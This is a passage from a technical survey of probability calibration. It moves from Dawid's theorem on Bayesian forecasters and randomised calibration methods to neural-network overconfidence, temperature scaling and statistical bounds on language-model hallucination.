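In the simplest case, the forecaster gives $P^*$ itself some prior probability $w$. Then $\Pi$ gives every weather record at least $w$ times its probability under $P^*$, so the forecaster's total log loss exceeds the loss from forecasting with the true chances by at most $\log(1/w)$. With $w=0.001$, the excess is at most 6.9 nats over all future days. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected number of days on which the forecast differs from the true chance by 0.1 or more is at most about 345.

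Absolute continuity is a very demanding condition that can fail even when the model is correct. Consider a forecaster who believes that rain falls independently each day with the same unknown chance, and starts with a uniform prior over that chance. After $r$ wet days out of $n$, the forecast for the next day is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. If the true chance is 0.7, the forecasts approach 0.7 and are calibrated. But the event that the long-run frequency of rain is exactly 0.7 has probability one under $P^*$ and zero under $\Pi$, because a uniform prior gives every single value probability zero. Absolute continuity therefore fails, and the forecaster's probabilities for the whole future never merge with the true ones.

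Next-day forecasts need less. Dawid notes that they approach the true chances if the model is correct, the data eventually determine its parameters and the prior leaves out no region of parameter values. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) describes results by David Freedman on when such priors converge to the truth. With independent trials and finitely many possible outcomes, a prior that covers every region always converges to the truth, but with infinitely many possible outcomes, most priors fail to do so for most hypotheses, in a topological sense of "most".

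A wrong model can pass the ordinary calibration test and fail others. Suppose rain follows a wet day with probability 0.8 and a dry day with probability 0.2. Half of all days are wet, so the forecaster with the uniform prior eventually forecasts about 0.5 every day and is calibrated. But on days after rain, it rains 80% of the time. Dawid recommends testing calibration on subsets of days like this one because the forecaster was certain it would be calibrated on them too, so a clear failure is evidence against the whole model.

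### Rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5

Dawid wondered whether some distribution $\Pi$ could be calibrated for every possible sequence, so that the forecaster's certainty would always be justified. He thought it doubtful but not impossible. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no such distribution exists. He let the true chance of rain each day be a function of the forecast that never equals the forecast. On days with a forecast of 0.3, for example, the frequency of rain then approaches some number other than 0.3.

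In a simpler version that has become standard, it rains on every day with a forecast below 0.5 and on no other day. Any method that computes its forecast from the past without randomising then has an ECE of at least 0.5.

The forecaster with the uniform prior would see this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
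| Weather | dry | wet | dry | wet | dry | wet | dry | wet |

The forecasts approach 0.5 and it rains on half the days, so a single bin around 0.5 would show no miscalibration. But a critic who separates the forecasts below 0.5 from the rest finds that it rained on every day with a forecast below 0.5 and on none of the other days. A forecaster with a different prior might notice that wet and dry days alternate, but would then face different weather, because the rule that determines the weather depends on the forecasts.

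The rule works only because it jumps at 0.5. If the chance of rain were a continuous function of the forecast, the forecaster could announce a probability equal to the resulting chance of rain, because every continuous function from $[0,1]$ to itself has a fixed point.

### Does the theorem convict Bayesians of overconfidence?

Dawid himself found the theorem troubling. Suppose a forecaster gives a median for each day's maximum temperature, and the actual maximum is above the median on 80 of the first 100 days. Under $\Pi$, whether each maximum lands above its median is a fair coin flip, so the chance of at least 80 is about 1 in 2 billion. An outsider would conclude that the forecaster's medians are too low. The forecaster has to attribute the record to luck, since $\Pi$ already fixes how to respond to every possible record.

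The same problem affects recalibration. Suppose it rained on only 20% of the days with a forecast of 30%. The forecaster already knew that record when arriving at the next 30%, so replacing it with 20% would give one event two probabilities on the same information, which Bayes' rule doesn't allow. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own distributions like any other statistical system, and revise or replace them when the record looks bad. He admitted that this breaks the rules of Bayesian consistency and doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

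Kadane accepted the theorem but rejected this interpretation. In his view, consistency requires only that a person's beliefs fit together, not that they are accurate or that anyone else should share them. He also pointed out that nobody could write down $\Pi$, because it would have to include a response to every future observation and every meteorological theory anyone might publish. Real forecasters can only approximate such a distribution, which is a good reason to check their record.

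Mark Schervish showed that every forecasting rule is miscalibrated on uncountably many sequences. Dawid answered that the worst of these sequences are still rare, because any computable Bayesian forecaster gives them probability zero. In 2013, Belot revived the charge in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, which uses topology instead of probability to measure how common miscalibration is. The argument can be illustrated with a game in which two players take turns extending a weather record by as many days as they like. On each turn, the second player makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keeps it dry otherwise, until the average error is at least 0.25 on either the low-forecast or the high-forecast days. The error reaches this level infinitely often, so the forecaster is miscalibrated whatever the first player does.

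Topologists call a property typical if the second player can always bring it about in this way. Miscalibration is therefore typical, yet a Bayesian must give it probability zero. Belot considers it arrogant to be certain of success at a task where failure is typical, so he doubts that rationality can require such certainty.

However, the second player could also add wet days until 99% of all days are wet, and on the next turn add dry days until only 1% are, so the frequency of rain never converges in a typical sequence. Weather with any stable long-run frequency is atypical in this sense, so we can infer little about the chance of success with real weather from the fact that calibration is also atypical. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, nevertheless think the charge can be strengthened. They object that a 2018 rejoinder by Cisewski and colleagues attributes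 conditions to Belot that he doesn't endorse.

Bayesians can also avoid the certainty by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events add up. Dawid's proof uses this rule, but he didn't think dropping it would change the general conclusion. Finite records support him, because even without the rule, $\Pi$ gives a probability of at most about 1.3% to an average error of 0.05 or more over 1,000 test days. The forecaster is no longer certain of being calibrated in the infinite limit but is still very confident of being close to calibrated over any long record.

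### Calibration without a model

To send rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, nature must know the forecast. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated on any sequence, without knowing anything about the weather. Nature may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but not the result of today's random draw. If the forecaster randomly picks either 0.49 or 0.51, nature has to choose the weather before knowing which, so it can't send rain only on the days with a forecast of 0.49.

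In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) outline a proof that treats forecasting as a game over a fixed number of days. The forecaster may forecast only $0, 1/k, 2/k,\dots,1$ and loses an amount equal to the calibration error. Suppose nature has to announce its strategy, which may be random. The forecaster can then calculate the true chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed value. Over enough days, the calibration error is no larger than the rounding error, apart from chance variation. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, going second gives no advantage in such a game if both players may randomise, so some random strategy for the forecaster does equally well without the announcement.

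That proof doesn't specify the strategy, but *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a very simple one. For each allowed forecast, the forecaster keeps a running gap, which is the number of wet days on which that forecast was used minus the number it implied. Suppose forecasts come in tenths. If the forecaster has said 0.4 on 50 days, of which 26 were wet, the gap for 0.4 is $26-20=6$. If 17 of the 40 days given 0.5 were wet, the gap for 0.5 is $17-20=-3$. The forecaster uses a forecast with a gap of zero if there is one. Otherwise, the forecaster finds two neighbouring forecasts with gaps of opposite sign and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average gap zero. In this example, the forecaster says 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3.

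The aim is to stop the sum of the squared gaps from growing quickly. To a first approximation, today's forecast changes the sum by twice its gap times its error. The expected value of gap times error is

$$\text{rain: }\tfrac13\cdot6\cdot0.6-\tfrac23\cdot3\cdot0.5=0.2,\qquad \text{dry: }-\tfrac13\cdot6\cdot0.4+\tfrac23\cdot3\cdot0.5=0.2.$$

The result is the same in both cases, so nature's choice doesn't affect it. If the forecaster had simply said 0.4 and it had rained, the product would have been 3.6. The remaining 0.2 comes from the distance between 0.4 and 0.5 and shrinks if the allowed forecasts are closer together. A slight variant of the method reduces the long-run calibration error to half the distance between neighbouring forecasts, or 0.05 here. With the best randomised methods, the error beyond such a fixed tolerance shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ days. *Faster online calibration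 without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) proved that this rate is the best possible in general.

Foster and Hart also show that a forecaster can achieve a weaker property, continuous calibration, without randomising. Continuous calibration pools days with nearly equal forecasts. The forecasts in the table above have this property because their errors just below 0.5 and at 0.5 cancel. It is possible even if each day's outcome can depend on that day's forecast.

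### What such forecasts are worth

Foster and Hart call their method "backcasting" because it corrects past calibration errors without trying to predict tomorrow's weather. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, notes that methods with guaranteed calibration often just converge to base rates, like the constant 0.7 in the barometer example.

Stricter tests don't solve this problem. Foster and Vohra describe a randomised method that is calibrated on every weather sequence, for every test set in any countable collection. The collection can include all the test sets that a computer program could pick from past weather and the current forecast. Dawid's Bayesian only expects to be calibrated. Foster and Vohra also describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true chances would almost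 always pass such a test, some randomised method with no knowledge of the weather passes it just as reliably on any sequence.

Unlike calibration, the Brier score rewards knowledge of the weather. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain scores 0.25, while one who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry day scores a perfect zero, although both are calibrated. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) therefore recommend the Brier score as a test of expertise. Like log loss, it is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, and they ask whether a forecaster can eliminate calibration error without increasing refinement error, in real time and with no assumptions about the weather.

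A simple rule does this by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. In the alternating weather, an expert who says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones has no refinement error, but has a Brier score of 0.0625 because of calibration error. From the second use of each forecast onwards, the rule turns 75% into 100% and 25% into 0%, and the average score falls towards zero. Foster and Hart prove that the rule eventually removes the expert's whole calibration error from the Brier score, on any sequence. Unlike the recalibration methods in the logistic regression examples, it doesn't need held-out cases from the same distribution. The rule's own forecasts can still be miscalibrated, but a randomised version is calibrated as well.

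Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that a forecaster who is calibrated by squared error is also calibrated by every other bounded proper loss. Improvement over an expert doesn't always carry over between losses. They construct perfectly calibrated forecasts that match a perfectly calibrated expert's refinement error under squared error but have a higher one under another proper loss. Sorting days by the expert's forecast and the new forecast together, and correcting the average within each combination, avoids this problem for all bounded proper losses. Log loss is unbounded and needs separate treatment.

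### Whether there is a true probability to match

Foster and Vohra define calibration using only forecasts and outcomes, with no $p^*$. Dawid already preferred this kind of definition in 1982. He thought a forecast should rarely be regarded as an estimate of an objective chance of rain. Such a chance might be the frequency of rain on all days alike in every relevant respect, but he doubted that forecasters could agree on which days those are.

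Höltgen argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and turns them into a number. A doctor who quotes an 87% risk of breast cancer has considered only that a woman carries a particular mutation and looked up how often carriers get the disease. Another doctor could use different features, or another table for the same features, and neither number would be the woman's true risk. Even the standard odds in roulette depend on ignoring how the ball moves. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that measured the ball's motion and predicted the results better than those odds.

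On this view, forecasts are useful if the predicted probabilities add up to the number of events that happen in each group of cases that matters for a decision. This doesn't require finding a true distribution. Well-specification then has a literal meaning only where someone has constructed the chances, as in a simulation or the artificial image labels that Bai and colleagues drew from a fitted model. For weather or disease, $p^*$ is part of the analyst's model. Proofs based on $p^*$ are still valid, but no hidden fact determines whether their assumptions hold.

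Höltgen uses a counting argument to explain why a method that was calibrated in the past should remain so. If a method's forecasts are too low by 0.2 on average in a large population of cases, fewer than 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 cases would show an average shortfall below 0.05. A good record on a large sample is therefore evidence of good calibration in the population, without any assumption about true chances. The argument does assume that the sample was not unusual and that future cases resemble the population. Weather that responds to the forecasts, as in the counterexample, would violate the second assumption.

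## Image classifiers since 2017

The forecasting rules at the end of the last section adjust after every outcome, but engineers usually train an image classifier once, on a fixed set of labelled photographs, and then apply it to new ones. Between 2005 and 2021, neural networks went from well calibrated to badly overconfident and then, in many cases, became well calibrated again. This history is a rough natural experiment on how data and network size affect calibration.

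### Calibration lost and regained

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared ten learning methods on eight yes-or-no problems, with 4,000 training cases for each. Neural networks were among the best calibrated, and recalibration made them slightly worse. The reliability diagrams showed only the best-calibrated of many versions of each method, so they show how well calibrated a well-tuned network could be, not how well calibrated a typical one was.

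Twelve years later, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested much larger networks. They trained some of them on 45,000 images from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The ECE here covers only the model's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any class. A Wide ResNet, a convolutional network that applies the same small filters all over an image, classified about 72% of new images correctly and had an ECE of 0.150. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 87%. A 110-layer ResNet had a higher ECE of 0.165. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, classified only 55% of the images correctly but had an ECE of 0.049.

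Guo and colleagues also varied one feature at a time. ECE rose as they made networks deeper or wider, and it fell as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It kept falling well past the level of weight decay that gave the best accuracy.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 models on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Vision Transformers, which use the Transformer design from language models, did especially well. A small one had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010, and a large one had 11.8% and 0.017. The best ImageNet model in the 2017 study had an ECE of 0.055.

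Many of the newer networks were larger than those of 2017, so size alone doesn't cause overconfidence. Developers had also pretrained many of them on huge image collections before fitting them to ImageNet, but the amount of pretraining data made little difference when Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet. With 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, the ECEs after a simple recalibration were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. They suspect that architecture matters more, but comparing older and newer networks can't settle this because too many things changed at once.

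### How a flexible network becomes overconfident

For each class $k$, a classifier computes a number $z_k$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$q_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Multiplying all the logits by 2 leaves their order unchanged, so the network predicts the same class with higher probability. Early in training, when the network still misclassifies many training images, this would raise the loss from its mistakes. Once it classifies every training image correctly, larger logits always lower the training loss. The same happens in logistic regression when the data are separable.

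Suppose a network has two classes to choose from, and the logit of the class it predicts is always $m$ higher than the other. The network classifies every training image correctly but only 72% of new ones.

| Margin | Confidence | Training log loss | Log loss on new images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 72% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.14 | 72% |

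A margin of 0.94 is best for new images, but training continues past it because the training loss keeps falling. As confidence approaches 1, the network becomes perfectly calibrated on the training images because it classifies all of them correctly. On new images, its ECE approaches its error rate of 0.28.

Real networks also keep learning useful features during this phase. In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs, the log loss on new images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so an engineer who tracked only accuracy would have kept training.

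Błasiok and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the loss on new data. Bai and colleagues' theorem on logistic regression showed that a model can be overconfident even without fitting its training data perfectly.

### Repeated images and fresh images

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tested this explanation by splitting the ECE on new data into two parts:

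$$\text{test ECE}\le\text{training ECE}+|\text{test ECE}-\text{training ECE}|.$$

One experiment used artificial photographs of cars and trucks from an image generator, which could supply as many examples as needed. One Vision Transformer was trained on 10,000 images for 100 passes, and another on a million different images for a single pass. Both therefore trained for equally long, but the second had a hundred times as many distinct examples.

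At first, the network trained on repeated images was well calibrated, with training and test ECEs both below 0.05, though it still misclassified more than 20% of new images. By about the thousandth batch, most of its predictions had a confidence of 0.9 or more. By the end, its training error and training ECE were close to zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error. The test ECE of the network trained on fresh images stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors.

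Fresh images prevent the runaway growth in confidence because the network has not seen the images in each batch before. If the logits grow too large, confident mistakes on the next batch raise the loss, and training reduces the logits again. This makes the network calibrated long before its predictions match the true probabilities. Another network had labelled the images, so the true probability of "truck" was essentially 0 or 1 for each image. A classifier that gets a fifth of the images wrong is still far from matching those probabilities.

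Carrell and colleagues repeated the measurements with several convolutional and non-convolutional architectures. The training ECE was always close to zero, and the gap between training and test ECE was never larger than the gap between training and test error. They have no proof of either pattern and say that neither is universal, but the 2017 results are consistent with them. If the Wide ResNet classified nearly all its training images correctly, its test ECE should be at most 0.28, and the measured value was 0.15. Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet on almost 600,000 photographs of house numbers, and it had a test error of 2% and an ECE of only 0.004.

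### Temperature scaling

If the logits are too large, the simplest remedy is to divide them all by one number. Guo and colleagues called this temperature scaling:

$$q_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the original probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A temperature of 2 changes them to 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The ranking of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. In the example with two classes, a network with a margin of 4 needs a temperature of about 4.2 to lower its confidence to 0.72.

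The method picks the temperature with the lowest log loss on held-out images. At that temperature,

$$\sum_i z_i^{(y_i)}=\sum_i\sum_k q_i^{(k)}z_i^{(k)},$$

where $i$ runs over the held-out images and $y_i$ is the correct class. The average logit of the correct class therefore equals the average logit that the adjusted probabilities imply. This is only one condition, so overconfidence on some images can still cancel underconfidence on others, as it did for the logistic curve on two overlapping groups.

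Temperature scaling worked well on the overconfident networks of 2017. It lowered the 110-layer ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013 and its log loss from 1.50 to 1.04 nats. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. With 100 classes, this method has 10,100 parameters, and they had only 5,000 held-out images to fit them. It overfitted and raised the ECE to 0.255.

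Dividing a model's log-odds by a single number, the temperature, can remove all its calibration error, as it did for Berta and colleagues' logistic regression on two normally distributed classes. Suppose two classes are equally common and the model's log-odds $z$ are normally distributed with variance $s^2$, around $m$ for one class and $-m$ for the other. The true log-odds given $z$ are the log of the ratio of the two normal densities, which is $2mz/s^2$, so the right temperature is $s^2/(2m)$. With $m=3$ and $s^2=12$, it is 2. If one class is more common, the correction also needs an intercept, as in Platt scaling.

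Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it doesn't need much held-out data. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 25,000 for ImageNet, but 872 held-out movie reviews were enough to lower a text classifier's ECE from 0.066 to 0.018. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the number of held-out cases from 32 to 8,192, and their results are consistent with the advice to use isotonic regression only with about 1,000 cases or more. Recalibrating an already well-calibrated model with a small held-out set made its predictions worse.

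### Choosing when to stop training

Engineers often stop training at the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the lowest log loss on held-out data. According to *Rethinking Early Stopping*, this has the same drawback as choosing a penalty by total loss. When Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, calibration error and refinement error reached their minima at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest total loss was best for neither.

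They therefore choose the epoch with the lowest refinement error, which they estimate by fitting a temperature after every epoch and measuring the remaining held-out loss. They tested this with two kinds of ResNet on three image datasets, training each network ten times. The new stopping rule generally gave a lower log loss on test images than the usual one when both were followed by temperature scaling. On tabular data, it helped in most cases with at least 10,000 examples, but results on smaller datasets were unclear.

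### Votes instead of true chances

Like any recalibration, temperature scaling leaves the grouping loss in place. It also depends on how the images were labeled. Often several people label each image, and the dataset records only the majority vote. If 70% of annotators see a cat in a blurry picture and 30% see a dog, the recorded label is "cat". The vote replaces the ground-truth conditional distribution with a more certain one.

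Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show the effect with three clusters of points, one of which has a 70/30 split between two classes. They trained a small network on majority votes and then fitted a temperature to additional majority votes. The fitted temperature of 0.62 raised the network's confidence. The ECE fell from 0.033 to 0.011 when measured against majority votes, but rose from 0.063 to 0.096 when measured against labels from randomly chosen annotators.

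The effect also appears with real photographs. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images that many people had labelled, the best temperature was 2.03 with majority-vote labels and 3.18 with the full distribution of labels. In Tao and colleagues' tests, one randomly chosen annotation per image worked as well as the full distribution, because random annotations preserve the annotators' disagreement on average.

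### When the images change

If a classifier trains only on sharp photographs, even unlimited training data doesn't ensure calibrated predictions on blurred ones. Two members of a flexible model class can agree on every sharp image and disagree on blurred ones, so training can't identify the true distribution even if the class contains it. A well-specified logistic regression is an exception as long as the true probability of each label given the image stays the same, because its weights, once learned, determine the probabilities for every input.

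Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured the effect of such a shift on ResNets by applying 16 kinds of distortion, each at five intensities, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling with undistorted images gave a low ECE on those images and on mildly distorted ones, but the ECE rose considerably under stronger distortion. The temperature is fixed, so it can't compensate when accuracy falls faster than confidence.

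An ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks, performed best on distorted images. If one network gives an image a 95% chance of being a cat and another gives it a 95% chance of being a dog, the average gives neither label more than 50%. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's benefit doesn't come from size alone.

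In the same study, Ovadia and colleagues tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, trained in a single pass over about 37 million examples. They created a shift by replacing some category values with random ones. The Brier score got worse as they replaced more values, and it was worse with temperature scaling than with no recalibration. Training on each example only once therefore doesn't protect a model against shift, although it kept Carrell and colleagues' network calibrated on images from the same source as its training data.

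Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on ordinary test data usually doesn't carry over to shifted data. Minderer and colleagues compared architectures instead of calibration methods and found the opposite. The architectures that were best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images were also best calibrated on a newly collected test set, on drawings and sculptures, and on photographs chosen to be difficult. As distortion grew, Vision Transformers lost calibration more slowly than most other models, and larger models usually lost it more slowly than smaller ones.

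### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Some newer classifiers are underconfident rather than overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this for all three they tested on ImageNet, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt classified about 86.2% of the images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, so its average confidence was about 77% if it was underconfident throughout. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE to 0.016.

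| Model and source | Test set | Error rate | ECE | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, Guo and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 0.049 | close to calibrated |
| ResNet-110, Guo and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 0.165 | overconfident |
| Small Vision Transformer, Minderer and colleagues | ImageNet | 19.4% | 0.010 | close to calibrated |
| Large Vision Transformer, Minderer and colleagues | ImageNet | 11.8% | 0.017 | close to calibrated |
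| ConvNeXt, Hekler and colleagues | ImageNet | 13.8% | 0.094 | underconfident |

The three studies used different bins, so small differences between them mean little.

The underconfidence probably comes from how developers now regularise such models. One common technique, label smoothing, trains the network on softened labels. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for the correct class is about 0.9 instead of 1, and the other classes share the rest. A network that learns these targets perfectly gives the correct class a probability of about 0.9 even when the class is certain, however much data it has. In the study by Minderer and colleagues, the only underconfident family was also the only one trained with label smoothing. They then trained networks with different amounts of smoothing. After temperature scaling, the network without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level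 of distortion, so they recommend training without it and recalibrating afterwards.

An underconfident model can seem robust to distortion because the gap between its confidence and accuracy may shrink as its accuracy falls. For example, if distortion lowers a model's confidence from 77% to 70% and its accuracy from 86% to 72%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2. Hekler and colleagues saw this pattern on the newly collected ImageNet test set, where the ECE of the three newer models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of three older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

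Recalibration removes this accidental margin of safety. It raises an underconfident model's confidence to match its accuracy on ordinary images, but that confidence is too high when images are distorted. At the strongest level of distortion, EVA's ECE was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. Whether to recalibrate such a model therefore depends on how closely future images will resemble the held-out images used for recalibration.

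These findings don't hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to four medical datasets, each with roughly 800 to 110,000 images, including X-rays and ultrasound scans. Convolutional networks, whether old or new designs, were consistently better calibrated than Transformers, although Vision Transformers had been among the best calibrated in Minderer and colleagues' study of ImageNet.

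Overconfidence also persists in other vision tasks. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven models that estimate the three-dimensional shape of a scene from images and give a confidence for every pixel. All seven were overconfident wherever the true shape was known, especially where their confidence was highest. Longer training didn't fix this. When the researchers trained the part of a model that outputs confidence to the lowest possible training loss, it was calibrated on the training images but overconfident on new ones, as in Carrell and colleagues' experiments. A correction with two constants fitted for each model and dataset removed most of the overconfidence across a dataset as a whole, but it was still wrong for individual scenes because the spread of errors varied between them. The researchers found no way to predict that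 spread without measurements from the scene itself.

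## Language models and facts seen only once in training

A language model is also a classifier, since it predicts the next token from the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text. A base model, a language model trained only to predict text, is therefore a learned distribution over texts or, given a prompt, over responses.

A base model that exactly matched the distribution of error-free training text would never produce a false statement. Real base models, however, produce plausible false statements, called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that such errors should be expected even when the training text is error-free, because matching the true distribution would require a prohibitive amount of data.

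The obstacle is the large number of rare facts. Suppose the frequencies of a billion facts follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common fact comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. After 100 million examples, about 22% of new examples would still contain a fact not seen before. That share would fall to 12% after a billion examples and 3% after ten billion.

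### Arbitrary and systematic facts

A missing fact is a problem only if the model can't work it out from the rest of the data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), the earlier paper behind this work, distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. Arithmetic is systematic, so a model can learn its rules from examples and apply them to new numbers, and there is no statistical reason for it to get sums wrong. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary because it follows from no rule. Learning birthdays is like fitting the free table from the first section, where the data for one input provide no information about any other.

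Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" is making good predictions. But if a program strings such predictions together into complete sentences about who ate what, where and when, almost all of those sentences will be false. Pretraining (the first stage of training, which produces the base model) optimizes only for good prediction, which is a different goal from true output.

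### Estimating the share of facts never seen

The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, called the singleton rate, is an estimate of the probability that the next example will contain a fact never seen before. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

We can see why this works by removing one example at random from a set of $N$. The chance that its fact appears nowhere among the other $N-1$ is exactly the singleton rate. If the examples are independent draws from one source, the removed example is no different from a new one, so the expected singleton rate in $N$ examples equals the expected share of unseen facts after $N-1$ examples. For any distribution of facts, the estimate is usually within about $1/\sqrt N$ of the actual share, up to a logarithmic factor.

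For example, suppose a training set has 10,000 mentions of birthdays, and 2,000 of them are for people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further mentions will be for people whose birthday is not in the training set.

Obituaries and the minutes of town meetings contain many facts that nobody repeats. Kalai and Vempala also point out that when frequencies follow a power law, as in Zipf's law, a constant share of items often appears exactly once even as the dataset grows. Developers raise the singleton rate further by removing duplicate documents.

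### Why a good predictor produces false statements

Kalai and Vempala extend calibration from forecasts to generated text. They call a model calibrated if, for every $z$, the statements that each have probability $z$ under the model have an average probability of $z$ in real text.

If the singleton rate is 20%, about 20% of real text on the subject consists of facts absent from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore give roughly that much probability to unseen statements. The training data doesn't show which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements. Kalai and Vempala prove that the rate of false statements is at least the singleton rate minus the model's miscalibration and two terms that are usually small.

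The first theorem covers only a model that writes without a prompt and never answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues removed both restrictions by comparing the task of producing statements with that of judging them.

Write $p$ for the distribution of real text, $\hat p$ for the model, $V$ for the set of valid statements and $E$ for the set of plausible but false ones. The judging task is a test in which half the cases are real statements drawn from $p$ and half are errors drawn evenly from $E$. Any language model can serve as a judge if we count a statement as accepted when $\hat p$ gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

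$$\text{err}\ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,$$

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of test cases that it misjudges. The last term is

$$\delta=\big|\hat p(T)-p(T)\big|,\qquad T=\{x:\hat p(x)>1/|E|\}.$$

It compares how often the model produces a statement from $T$, the set it considers relatively likely, with how often real text contains one.

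The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately. A false statement that the judge accepts makes up more than $1/|E|$ of the model's output but only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$.

Next, let $B$ be the set of statements below the threshold. Real text contains only valid statements, so the valid ones that the judge rejects make up $p(B)/2$ of the test. The model gives $B$ a total probability of at least $p(B)-\delta$. The valid statements in $B$ have a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, because there are at most $|V|$ of them, each with probability at most $1/|E|$. The false statements in $B$ therefore have a total probability of at least $p(B)-\delta-|V|/|E|$. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

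The theorem implies that whatever makes valid statements hard to recognise also makes them hard to produce. Too little data can have this effect, and so can a misspecified model class.

### Why log loss makes δ small

Multiply the model's probability for every statement in $T$ by $1+\alpha$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) derive the log loss of the adjusted model:

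$$\ell(\alpha)=\ell(0)+\log\big(1+\alpha\,\hat p(T)\big)-p(T)\log(1+\alpha).$$

The slope of the loss at $\alpha=0$ is $\hat p(T)-p(T)$, so $\delta$ is the size of the slope. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small adjustment in the right direction lowers the loss. For example, if the model produces statements from $T$ 90% of the time but only 80% of real text is in $T$, the best adjustment lowers the loss by 0.044 nats.

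Training removes the error only if the model class can approximate the adjustment that corrects it and the optimiser finds that adjustment, as with Błasiok and colleagues' theorem on post-processing.

A small $\delta$ is also a much weaker condition than full calibration, since it involves only one threshold. A model that gives every plausible statement the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero without having learned anything. Unlike the distance from the true distribution, $\delta$ is easy to estimate by sampling real texts and model outputs and comparing the share of each above the threshold.

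### The bound for arbitrary facts

For facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues assume that each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list and independently of all other answers. A training example either gives the correct answer or abstains. The singleton rate, sr, is now the number of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of examples $N$. With probability at least 99%, every training method gives a model with

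$$\text{err}\ge \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\text{number of wrong answers}}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

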